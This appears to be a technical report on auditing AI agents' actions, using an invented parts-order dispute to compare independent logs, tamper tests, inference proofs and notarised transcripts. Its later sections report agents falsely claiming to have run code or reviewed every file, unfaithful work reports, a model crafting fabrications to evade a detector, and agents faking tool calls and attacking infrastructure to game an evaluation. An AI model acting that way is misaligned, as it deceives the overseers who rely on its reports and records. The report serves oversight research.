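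In an earlier test, the script found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions the team had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. After the team read the records and added exemptions, it flagged only one clean record. An auditor working with an unfamiliar harness should therefore expect false alarms until someone has worked out what that harness normally writes.

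The team also gave a model the rules and the outside records and asked it to add fabrications that the script would miss. The script caught newly written text in all 65 attempts, but it missed repeated genuine sentences from the same record in all 35, because it checked only whether a sentence had ever passed the boundary. A stricter version lets each recorded item support only one entry. After a one-line repair, that version stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. In an order log, the same kind of repetition would turn one genuine order for 500 into two, so every order should carry a unique number.

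#### A harness that lies to the model too

The proxy's copy cannot expose a false record if the harness gives the model the same false information. To test this, the team modified a harness to change the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The false pass also appeared in the proxy's copy. The environment recorder, however, had the test program's exit code, a number returned when a program ends that indicates success or failure. There was a failing result to change in 11 of 14 runs, and the exit code exposed the false pass in all 11. The check raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

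An exit code shows whether a program failed but not what it printed. Suppose B accepts 500 units and A's harness reports to the model that B accepted 50. The program that sent the order finished normally, so its exit code does not reveal the change. The harness can also change the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model and so never reaches the proxy. One of the two alterations the script missed was a change to a run's last output.

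All of this took place in sandboxes, on programming tasks of at most seven minutes. In a sandbox, a recorder can monitor every process and file. A purchasing agent's environment includes B's stock system and C's trucks, where A can't put a recorder.

#### Who runs the second writer

Dai and colleagues assume that the sandbox operator is honest. But in the dispute over the surplus parts, A is the suspect, and if A runs both the harness and the recorders, it can rewrite both records. The model provider keeps its own copies of the model calls, which A can't change. Dai's team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the proxy's copy byte for byte. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. D should therefore ask A to retrieve these copies routinely, because the provider may no longer have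 them once a dispute begins.

### When a claim about an agent can be settled

Zhao and colleagues start from the claims firms make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". For such a claim to be checkable, the firm must specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every action covered and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

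Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails documents. The policy is that every external email with an attachment needs prior approval from a signed-in person, and that the approval must name the recipient and the attachment's digest. The agent writes a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass, records deliveries. The firm claims that all such emails in March 2026 met the policy. The case then goes through five states of evidence:

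| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| For one email, the agent's log, the server's approval and the gateway's delivery agree | This email complied, but the other emails in March are still open |
| For another email, the agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
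| For a third email, the agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed and hash-chained log has three emails, but the gateway has four from the same account | Undecidable for the extra email, which a person may have sent |

The confirmation in the chat window doesn't count as approval because the agent's own interface wrote it. In the row with the lost log, the auditor can't report a violation either, because someone may have given an approval that is missing from the surviving records.

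From this case Zhao and colleagues draw three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can call a claim supported:

- Coverage: something must rule out a violating action that nobody recorded.
- Authorisation: where the policy requires approval, an independent record must show that a person approved this action with these arguments.
- Completeness beyond integrity: signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the firm's digests can't stand in for coverage.

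The proofs apply the argument from two histories to a simple model in which the audited firm may leave actions out of its own log, but independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. In the coverage proof, the second history adds a violation on a route that the independent records don't cover, and the firm omits it from its log. The records are the same in both histories, so an auditor can't call the claim supported in either. The added violation changes none of the firm's signatures or digests, which proves the integrity condition. In the authorisation proof, the second history has the same emails but lacks one person's approval.

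So refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose A claims that its agent never orders more than a manager has approved. One order for 500 refutes this if the complete set of approvals covers only 50. To support the claim, D would need records of every order A's agent placed with any supplier.

The authorisation condition could even have prevented the dispute. If the manager's approval had named the quantity and B's agent had checked it before accepting, B would have rejected the order for 500. If the approval had read only "order more parts", the order would have passed the check.

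Zhao and colleagues' model assumes easier conditions for auditors than the firms' situation provides. In the model, the audited firm may omit an action but never records one that it did not take, whereas A recorded an order for 50 that its agent never placed. The model also assumes that the independent writers are accurate, although in the email case they are other teams at the same firm. B is a separate firm that A can't control, but B wants to be paid for 500 units, so D can't assume that B's figure is right.

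### Mutual logs, witnesses and replay

Computer scientists had worked on the same problem for ordinary networked computers long before language-model agents existed. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system in which each computer logs its messages in such a way that the sender and the receiver hold proof of each other's entries. Applied to the order, it works like this:

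1. A's computer logs "sent B an order for 500". It sends B the message along with a signed digest that covers A's log up to and including this entry.
2. B's computer checks the signature, logs "received an order for 500 from A" together with A's digest, and returns an acknowledgment with a signed digest of its own log.
3. Each firm now holds signed evidence of what the other one logged. If A later shows D a log with "sent B an order for 50" at that place, its digest won't match the one that A signed.

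A could try to keep two logs, one to show B and another to show C. The system therefore assigns each computer several witnesses, which are other computers that check it. B and C pass A's signed digests to A's witnesses, which request the section of A's log that connects the digests. If A has kept two logs, it can't produce a single chain that contains both digests.

The witnesses also check A's behaviour by running a reference copy of its software on the inputs from A's log and comparing the outputs with the logged ones. The software has to be deterministic, so any difference proves that A's computer did something the reference software would not have done. Only one computer among A's and its witnesses' has to be correct, far fewer than consensus requires. But PeerReview detects a fault only after it has happened, while consensus prevents the correct nodes' copies from ever conflicting.

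Replay takes a lot of computing. With two witnesses per file server, each server could handle only about a third as many requests, although it could postpone the checks to quiet periods.

PeerReview has to be built into each application. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues avoided this in *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010) by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The program that runs the virtual machine logs every message and everything else that could affect the outcome, such as the exact point at which an interrupt arrived. An auditor with a copy of the original software can then replay the whole run.

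The auditor doesn't have to trust the program that keeps this log. If the operator falsifies the messages in it, they no longer match the digests that other parties hold. If the operator changes the software and logs the messages correctly, the replay fails wherever the original software couldn't have produced those messages.

To test the design, Haeberlen and colleagues examined 26 cheats for the video game Counter-Strike. All 26 had to be installed in the virtual machine, so replay would expose every one. But it would catch only four of them regardless of how a cheater built them. A determined cheater could move some of the others outside the machine, for instance by pointing a camera at the screen and having a robot arm type on the keyboard. The replay would then show correct software receiving unusually skilful input.

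The method suits a harness better than a language model, because a model's computation is much harder to reproduce exactly. A's harness is an ordinary program, and the auditor can treat the model's replies as its inputs. Given a tool call for 500, a correct reference harness would write "ordered 500", so the entry "ordered 50" would prove that A ran something else. But if the reference harness copies the wrong field, the replay also produces "ordered 50" and the audit finds nothing. The auditor also needs to know that the model actually gave the logged reply, and the provider could prove this by signing the reply.

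Neither system can detect a false report about the outside world. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. They suggest comparing its report with other sources, such as nearby stations or a satellite image.

### What consensus adds once several firms write

Suppose the firms now require everyone involved in an order to write an entry. A's harness has written "ordered 50" at position 812. B's harness writes "received an order for 500", and C's harness later writes "carried 500 units". The log can't show which quantity is correct, but it preserves all three entries as first written.

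In a plain shared log, firm B can read firm A's entry before writing its own and adjust its account to fit. The firms can prevent this by submitting their entries in two rounds. In the first, each firm submits only a digest of its entry, computed with a long random string and the firm's name. Including the name keeps a firm from copying another's digest and later claiming the same text as its own. The firms submit the texts only once the log holds all the digests, so each firm has committed to its account before seeing the others'.

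Consensus makes all correct nodes agree on the order of entries, including whether C's digest came before B's text, so C can't later deny having seen B's figure first. Two firms could get the same effect by exchanging signed digests directly. With three or more, the log saves them from working out who had seen what. A firm might refuse to reveal its text, but everyone can see that it committed to one.

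The two rounds don't hide anything the firms already know. B's agent confirmed an order for 500 to A's agent at the time, so A could have known B's figure before either of them wrote anything. The method works better against lies that depend on a number the liar hasn't seen. If B shipped 450 units and wants to bill for 500, it has to commit to 500 without knowing whether C counted the crates.

D now has one entry with 50 and two with 500. It would be a mistake to treat this as a vote, because the entries concern different facts:

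| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| B's entry, "received an order for 500" | A ordered 500 | B made up the figure |
| C's entry, "carried 500 units" | B shipped 500 | A ordered 50, and B shipped too many |
| The model provider's copy of the tool call | A's model asked for 500 | A's harness changed the figure before sending the order |
| A's order for 500 with A's signature, kept by B | Software with A's key ordered 500 | Someone stole the key |

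C's entry fits A's account as well as B's, so it hardly helps D decide who is right about the order. The signed order nearly settles the dispute, because B couldn't have produced it without A's key and A can't explain it as a mistake at B's warehouse. So the firms should require a signature on every order between agents, and B should refuse orders without one.

### Collusion and borrowed figures

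Having several writers helps only if at least one of them is willing to contradict the others. Suppose A and B want to hide 450 units from the tax office. They both write 50, so their digests and texts match. C's entry would expose them, unless C joins in or copies the quantity from B's shipping note. In either case, D finds three records that agree, and the log has worked as designed.

D's node doesn't help here because it only stores what the other firms submit. If the firms added three more auditors as ledger nodes, they would still have no additional witness to the order.

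PeerReview has the same limit. If a faulty computer sends an incriminating message only to an accomplice, and the accomplice behaves correctly towards everyone else, no correct computer can prove the fault. Haeberlen and colleagues reply that such a fault has little practical relevance, because the faulty computers behave correctly as far as the correct ones can observe. This is reasonable for a file server but less convincing for purchases, where the victim may be a tax office that takes no part in the system.

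Records can also agree without collusion. If C's driver never counts the crates and C's software copies the figure from B, C's entry just repeats B's. An auditor therefore needs to ask how each writer learned the number. A count from C's own scales would be independent evidence, even if less precise.

### Actions that cross no recorded boundary

A second writer, such as a proxy, records only the actions that pass through it. In their strictest runs, Dai and colleagues closed every network route except the one through the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of those 84 runs. A firm would find it harder to confine a purchasing agent this way, because the agent needs websites, email and other firms' agents to do its job.

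Suppose A's agent also orders parts from the web shop of firm E, which doesn't belong to the shared log. If A's harness writes nothing, B and C have no record of the order either. The model proxy would have a record of the tool call, unless the harness reached a model through another account. If the model provider runs the tool on its own servers, no process starts on A's computer, so the environment recorder misses the action. Zhao and colleagues accordingly say that even an auditor with all the required records cannot establish that no action bypassed every recorded path.

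The firms can make completeness easier to check by claiming only that the log contains every order A's agent placed with B. That claim can be checked against B's order book, provided that B keeps a full one, whereas checking all of the agent's orders would require a similar book from every supplier. B must also know which orders came from the agent and which from A's employees. The extra email in Zhao and colleagues' case stayed undecidable because a person may have used the same account, so A should give its agent an account and a signing key that nobody else uses.

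For orders with outsiders, D could fall back on a traditional method and ask A's bank for a list of payments. The list would include an order from E's web shop once A had paid for it, but not an order that A cancelled or never paid for.

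## Authorship: whether the named model produced the logged output

A might defend itself by blaming the model. Suppose the entry at position 812 also names a large, expensive model as the source of the order. A's signature shows only that software with A's key signed the entry. It doesn't show which model ran, with which weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds) or on which prompt. A could have run a cheaper model or written the tool call by hand.

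A may not know which model ran either. A customer of a hosted model receives only text. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the customer can't tell from that text which model wrote it, or whether the provider compressed the weights more than advertised, cut the answer short, or failed to use the promised randomness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds hidden prompts and the amount of reasoning to this list. Parties other than the provider can also interfere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute another model to save money, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the customer.

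If the provider signed every reply, A couldn't invent one. But the provider's signature would also identify only a key, so the provider could sign a reply from the wrong model.

### The claim to be proved

Authorship means that

$$y = M(x, r),$$

where $M$ is the named model, $x$ the logged input, $r$ a random seed and $y$ the logged output. The input is everything the model received. For A's agent, that includes the standing instructions, the list of tools, the manager's request and any text from B's catalogue. The seed matters because a model only computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the server then draws a token at random. Once $r$ is fixed, so is the draw.

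Whoever picks the seed can influence the output. Suppose the model gives "50" a probability of 98% and "500" a probability of 1%. Someone who wants 500 can try about a hundred seeds until it comes up, and the equation will then be true. Solberg's system derives the seed from a random number that the customer supplies, so the provider can't choose it. Here the customer is A, which has its own stake in the outcome, so the firms might have the ledger nodes supply the number after A has logged a digest of its input.

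The model's name also needs a fixed meaning. In Solberg's version of the equation, $y = F(W, x, r)$, the weights $W$ appear separately, and the provider publishes a commitment to them, a digest that it can't later match to other weights. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the digest. If they are secret, the commitment shows only that the provider used the same weights throughout. This is still useful because, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, outside evaluators currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

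### Running the model again

D could run the model on $x$ with seed $r$ and compare the result with $y$. But repeated runs often differ, even with the same seed. GPUs do most of a model's arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions. The resulting tiny differences occasionally change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model outputs. Solberg points out that a single changed token then changes every later one.

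In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, described a fix in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a GPU, so that the additions for each request happen in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Two runs of the same request on the same software and hardware then match bit for bit, though they are somewhat slower.

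Solberg replaced floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't change the result. An integer version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B generated 27.5 tokens per second for a single request, compared with 25.3 for a standard 8-bit version. With 32 requests at once, it reached 79% of the 8-bit version's speed.

If replay is exact, the ledger nodes could include it in $Q$, the test that an entry must pass. Each node would run the model and reject any entry whose output differed. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, consider this impractical for large models because every node has to repeat the computation. All four firms would also need the weights, which rules out models whose weights the provider keeps secret. Only the provider can rerun those models, and it may be the party under suspicion.

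#### Comparing runs that differ slightly

Most servers still use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some checks tolerate small differences. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed *TOPLOC*, in which the server stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output. A verifier with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and checks whether the resulting activations are close enough to the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the activations themselves. In the team's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

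*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a match shows the text is consistent with the model, but not that the model produced it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which a trusted copy of the model predicts each token using the same seed as the original run, and the verifier measures how far the logged tokens differ from the predictions. The provider does no additional work. Within 300 tokens, this check distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the proper one almost perfectly. A variant that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens.

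These results don't apply directly to position 812, because an order is short and the firms disagree about a single number in it. If the model gave "50" a much higher probability than "500", a logged "500" would stand out. If the two probabilities were almost equal, rounding differences could explain either number, and D couldn't tell an honest run from an altered one. Exact replay would settle the matter, but only if the provider had served the model reproducibly from the start.

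### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince D that $y = M(x, r)$ without showing D the weights. The provider publishes its commitment to the weights once. For each reply, it then computes a proof that anyone can check later.

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's work, and checking a product is far easier than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple way to do this in the 1970s. To check that the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $U$ and $V$ is $Z$, pick a random vector $t$ and test whether

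$$U(Vt) = Zt.$$

The check takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes $n^3$. For $n = 5{,}000$, the check needs about 1,700 times fewer multiplications. If the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime $p$, a wrong $Z$ passes with probability at most $1/p$.

Proof systems for language models build on the same idea but don't require the verifier to hold the matrices. The prover commits to every intermediate value of the run. Random tests then expose any value that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The random numbers come from a hash of the commitments, so the prover can't know them before it commits, and no verifier has to be present. For rounding and similar steps, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a lookup table.

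Because the system works with remainders, a false value could pass for the true one if both have the same remainder, as 14 and 2 do on a 12-hour clock. Solberg's system uses a 31-bit prime, so it also has to prove that every value is small enough to rule this out. Solberg calculates a soundness error of $2^{-103}$, which is roughly the chance that a given attempt at forgery succeeds.

#### What researchers had proved by November 2026

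Such proofs are now feasible for models larger than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In January 2025, *TopLoc*, the first version of Ong's paper, estimated that a proof for a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to generate and 18 days to check. As late as December 2025, Grigor and colleagues considered these proofs feasible only for models the size of GPT-2.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. This appears to be the largest model for which anyone has proved an output. Solberg's *Sable* followed later that month and used smaller models but longer texts. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured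 zkLLM, a 2024 system.

| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 59 seconds for the next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | no |

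Proving an output still takes much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec gives an overhead of about 72 times per GPU for FlashProve, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. For Sable the overhead is 41 to 50 times, and proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. A chat service with millions of users could hardly afford that for every reply. But if A's agent makes 100 such calls a day, the proofs cost $6.40 a day, which is small compared with a $9,000 dispute. A day's proofs would take up more than 13 gigabytes, so the firms should log only each proof's digest and store the proof itself elsewhere.

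The four nodes could add such a proof to $Q$, because they can check it using only public data. They have no comparable way to check whether B set aside 500 units.

#### What the proofs cover

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token and shows that it was the most probable one. A tool call of 40 tokens would need 40 proofs, or an optional policy that checks every token against a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so cutting the last digit from "order 500" leaves "order 50". In a structured tool call, the same cut would also remove the closing bracket, which a careful verifier would notice. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the sampling and where the reply ends.

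Each of Sable's proofs reveals some information about the model's weights. Anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out the weights completely, so Solberg recommends the system only for open-weight models.

Both systems prove the computations of an integer version of the model, which doesn't always behave like the original. On ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. The loss in ability is smaller than this suggests, since scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by less than two points for two related models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The proof applies only to the integer version, so if A's provider served the 16-bit original, it can't later use the integer version to prove what the original wrote.

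Song's system is meant to produce proofs for models served in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, without changing how they are served. So far it has produced a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using 450 seconds of GPU time, and has been tried on parts of larger models.

FlashProve's developers proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that its protocol is sound. Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Such a mismatch left the first specification of Fast Tendermint unsafe, so an auditor should treat it as a risk.

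#### Checking part of the run

A provider can avoid most of the computation needed for a proof by proving only a random part of each run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the activations, which takes about 6 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a similar approach in which the provider proves whole layers, and reports running it on a model with 70 billion parameters.

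These checks may miss a small change. If a run has 80 parts and the verifier samples eight of them, a provider that falsifies one part goes undetected nine times out of ten. A provider that cheats on thousands of requests would soon be caught, but D has only one disputed order. *Seal, Then Sample* also does not establish whether all calculations that pass its checks produce the same output tokens.

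Customers can also check the work while the model runs. In *Maverick* (2026), a system unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, a customer's computer sends the large multiplications to a server and verifies the results as they arrive. The server does no work beyond the usual inference. This would protect A against a dishonest provider, but it probably helps D less, because D arrives weeks later and would have to rely on A's account of the check.

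### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes a digest of the software it has loaded and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A remote customer can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending any data. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have described a design in which customers' data is readable only on servers that pass such a check.

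If the digest covers both the weights and the serving software, the attestation is evidence that the named model ran. The method works with ordinary floating-point models. According to Grigor and colleagues, it makes inference at most about 30% slower, so it adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. But D must know which digest belongs to which model, and somebody must have examined the software behind it, because a server program that quietly swaps models would also receive a valid attestation.

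The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks on the protected areas of widely used server processors. With access to the machine, they recovered the keys that sign attestations in some cases. Somebody with such a key can falsely attest that a particular model ran. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's stated threat model for its H100 GPU excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

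This matters in a dispute because the suspect may own the machine. A provider that runs the model in its own data centre has full physical access to the hardware. Attestation is stronger evidence if the server belongs to a cloud company with no interest in the order. It can't make up for a stolen key, in which case D again knows only that someone used the key.

### Notarised transcripts

Grigor and colleagues built VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a system for agents that use a model over the internet. They assume that the model provider is honest but that the firm running the agent may not be.

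A's harness talks to the provider over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. During a session, both sides share secret keys, so A's own recording proves nothing to D, for the same reason that PBFT's authentication codes prove nothing to outsiders. VET adds a notary to the connection:

1. A's harness and the notary split the session's secrets between them, so that neither can complete the connection alone.
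2. Together they run the session with the provider's server. Only the harness can read the text, and the provider doesn't need to change anything.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript without having seen its contents.
4. The harness gives D the relevant parts of the transcript and hides the rest, such as A's password for the service. D checks these parts against the notary's signature.

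Each agent also has an identity document that lists the model, the server's address, the notary's key, and digests of the functions that build requests and extract tool calls from replies. This lets D check that the order for 500 was extracted from the provider's reply by the agreed procedure. Other components of the agent can use other kinds of proof. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined proof is sound if every component's proof is sound. An attacker who can defeat one component's proof can defeat the combined proof.

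In their tests, a direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. With a notary, the first message took about 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6, because each request resends the whole conversation. The fastest model had the greatest relative slowdown, almost eightfold by the 32nd message. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for parts that C will deliver by truck. For public data such as market prices, the team relayed the messages through attested hardware, which added 1% to 20% to the response time. But the relay handles unencrypted text, so it is less suitable for confidential prompts.

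The transcript proves what the provider's server sent, but not which model produced it. It would stop A from inventing a tool call, but it wouldn't reveal that the provider had quietly switched to a cheaper model. The notary could also help A forge a transcript, though sharing the role among several independent notaries would make this harder. VET doesn't yet guarantee that a proof is recent, so A could present an old transcript or show only the replies that suit it. The firms could reduce this risk by requiring every request to contain a fresh random number from the log.

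The methods also differ in how long their evidence stays secure. FlashProve and Sable base their proofs on hash functions, while VET's sample identity document lists a notary key on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Notarised transcripts therefore need to be anchored early and renewed, like the log's own signatures.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

D can check a model's output against its internal computation, including every multiplication, by repeating the computation or checking a proof of it. Neither method establishes what the computation means. A proof for the output 500 doesn't show why the weights led to that number, and finding an explanation in the model's internal states is a separate problem.

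Suppose D receives a valid proof that the named model, given $x$ and $r$, emitted "order 500". The proof does not check whether $x$ is accurate. If A's harness had copied the manager's "50" into the prompt as "500", the model would have repeated the mistake, and the proof would still be valid. D can detect this by comparing $x$ with a request that the manager signed. But if $x$ also contains the line "12 units left in stock", only someone who knows what was in A's warehouse can tell whether that line was true.

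The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the model produces its text. A's harness could have dropped the call, changed the quantity or sent the order twice, and $y = M(x, r)$ would still hold. To establish that the order went out, D needs the signed order that B kept. If that order is also for 500, D can conclude that 500 was already in the model's output and that the harness introduced "50" only when it wrote the log entry.

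Finally, the equation contains no date. It holds for a run that A's agent made on the day of the order, and also for one that somebody at A made weeks later after trying prompts until one produced a convenient answer. A harness could also call the model ten times on the day and act on the most convenient reply, and each reply could have a valid proof. To rule out both, A must commit the digests of $x$ and $y$ to the log before it sends the order, and the log must cover every call to the model.

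## Reports and reasons: what an agent says it did and why

A proof can establish that the named model wrote an output, but the output may itself contain statements about what the agent did and why. Suppose the firms' log holds three texts from A's run on the day of the order:

| Text | Content | What D can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatched call | An order to B for 500 units | The signed order that B kept |
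| The report, which is the agent's closing message to the manager | "I ordered 50 units, as requested" | The dispatched calls and their results |
| The written reasoning, which the model produced before the call | "Stock is low, so ordering extra" | The model's computation |

The report and the reasoning are both A's own account of what it did and why. Even the entry at position 812 may come from that account, since A's harness could have copied "ordered 50" from the closing message.

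Consensus treats all three texts alike, because the nodes check each one's signature and format but not its truth. The firms could add a test to $Q$ that compares the reported quantity with the quantity in the logged call, since every node can compute that from the log. They can't write such a test for the reasoning, because no entry records why the model arrived at 500. D therefore needs to know how often narration is wrong, especially as the models that Dai and colleagues tested overestimated how much support narration had.

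### How often agents misreport their actions

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3. The model had no tool for running code, yet it repeatedly claimed to have run Python programs and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI later blamed the graders used in training, which had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. To fix this, OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

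Newer models still make such claims. Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, for instance to audit a billing service for security problems or to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for every model to take in at once. A program checked the tool records to see whether at least one distinctive line from each file had reached the agent. Another model then classified what the agent's final message and saved report claimed about coverage. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of all runs:

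| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All twelve models | 32.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 35.9 |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. The rate for the three GPT-5.6 models was 93.6%, although OpenAI released them after its remedy for o3. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

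The team made the tasks long and demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore weak evidence about short tasks, such as placing one order. They are more relevant if A's manager asks the agent to compare forty suppliers and it reports having done so.

For everyday work, the best evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from these sessions with the tool records that preceded them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

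They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. Only 13 misstated an action, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent wrote a fix, uploaded it and reported that it was "already on that PR", meaning a set of proposed changes. The agent had uploaded the fix, but the developers had merged those changes more than an hour before the fix existed, so it wasn't included. A's agent could make the same kind of mistake by sending an order and reporting that B will deliver on Friday, when B has only acknowledged receipt. D couldn't refute that report by finding the dispatched call.

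Other counts are much lower because they measure something narrower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had described and found that 10.3% of those failures, not of all runs, involved a false account of the agent's actions.

Developers report progress on their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of Smyth and colleagues' runs. Both results can be right, since a model can improve on one kind of report and not on another. D would need a rate for purchasing agents under realistic conditions, including ordinary faults.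 *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) lists inaccessible files and broken tools among the triggers for deception, and a supplier's website going down might have a similar effect.

### Checking a report against the calls

Even an accurate report leaves out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, so some omission is unavoidable, but these omissions mean D can't reconstruct a run from the closing message.

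The omissions and errors may also follow a pattern. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each agent's stated plan, its actual tool calls and its report. When the agent had kept to its plan, the report resembled the calls. The further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan. The comparison is coarse because it sorts actions into six types and ignores details such as quantities. Still, an agent asked by a manager for 50 might similarly report a number closer to 50 than the true one.

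A language model can do some of the checking, but how well depends on the method. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to judge whether the calls supported each claim. It agreed with a human reader on only 56% of 99 sampled claims and usually erred in the agent's favour, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Yang and colleagues had more success with a GPT-6 Astra detector that looks for the kinds of error they had catalogued. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in ordinary reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% of the unfaithful claims when given only a one-sentence request.

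Both methods compare the report with the tool records, and a replicated log helps protect those records. If A's harness commits each call as it dispatches it, nobody at A can later change the recorded calls to fit the report. The harness must take these entries from the code that carries out the calls, not from the model's text, because an agent can write text that looks like a call. Smyth and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. The evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

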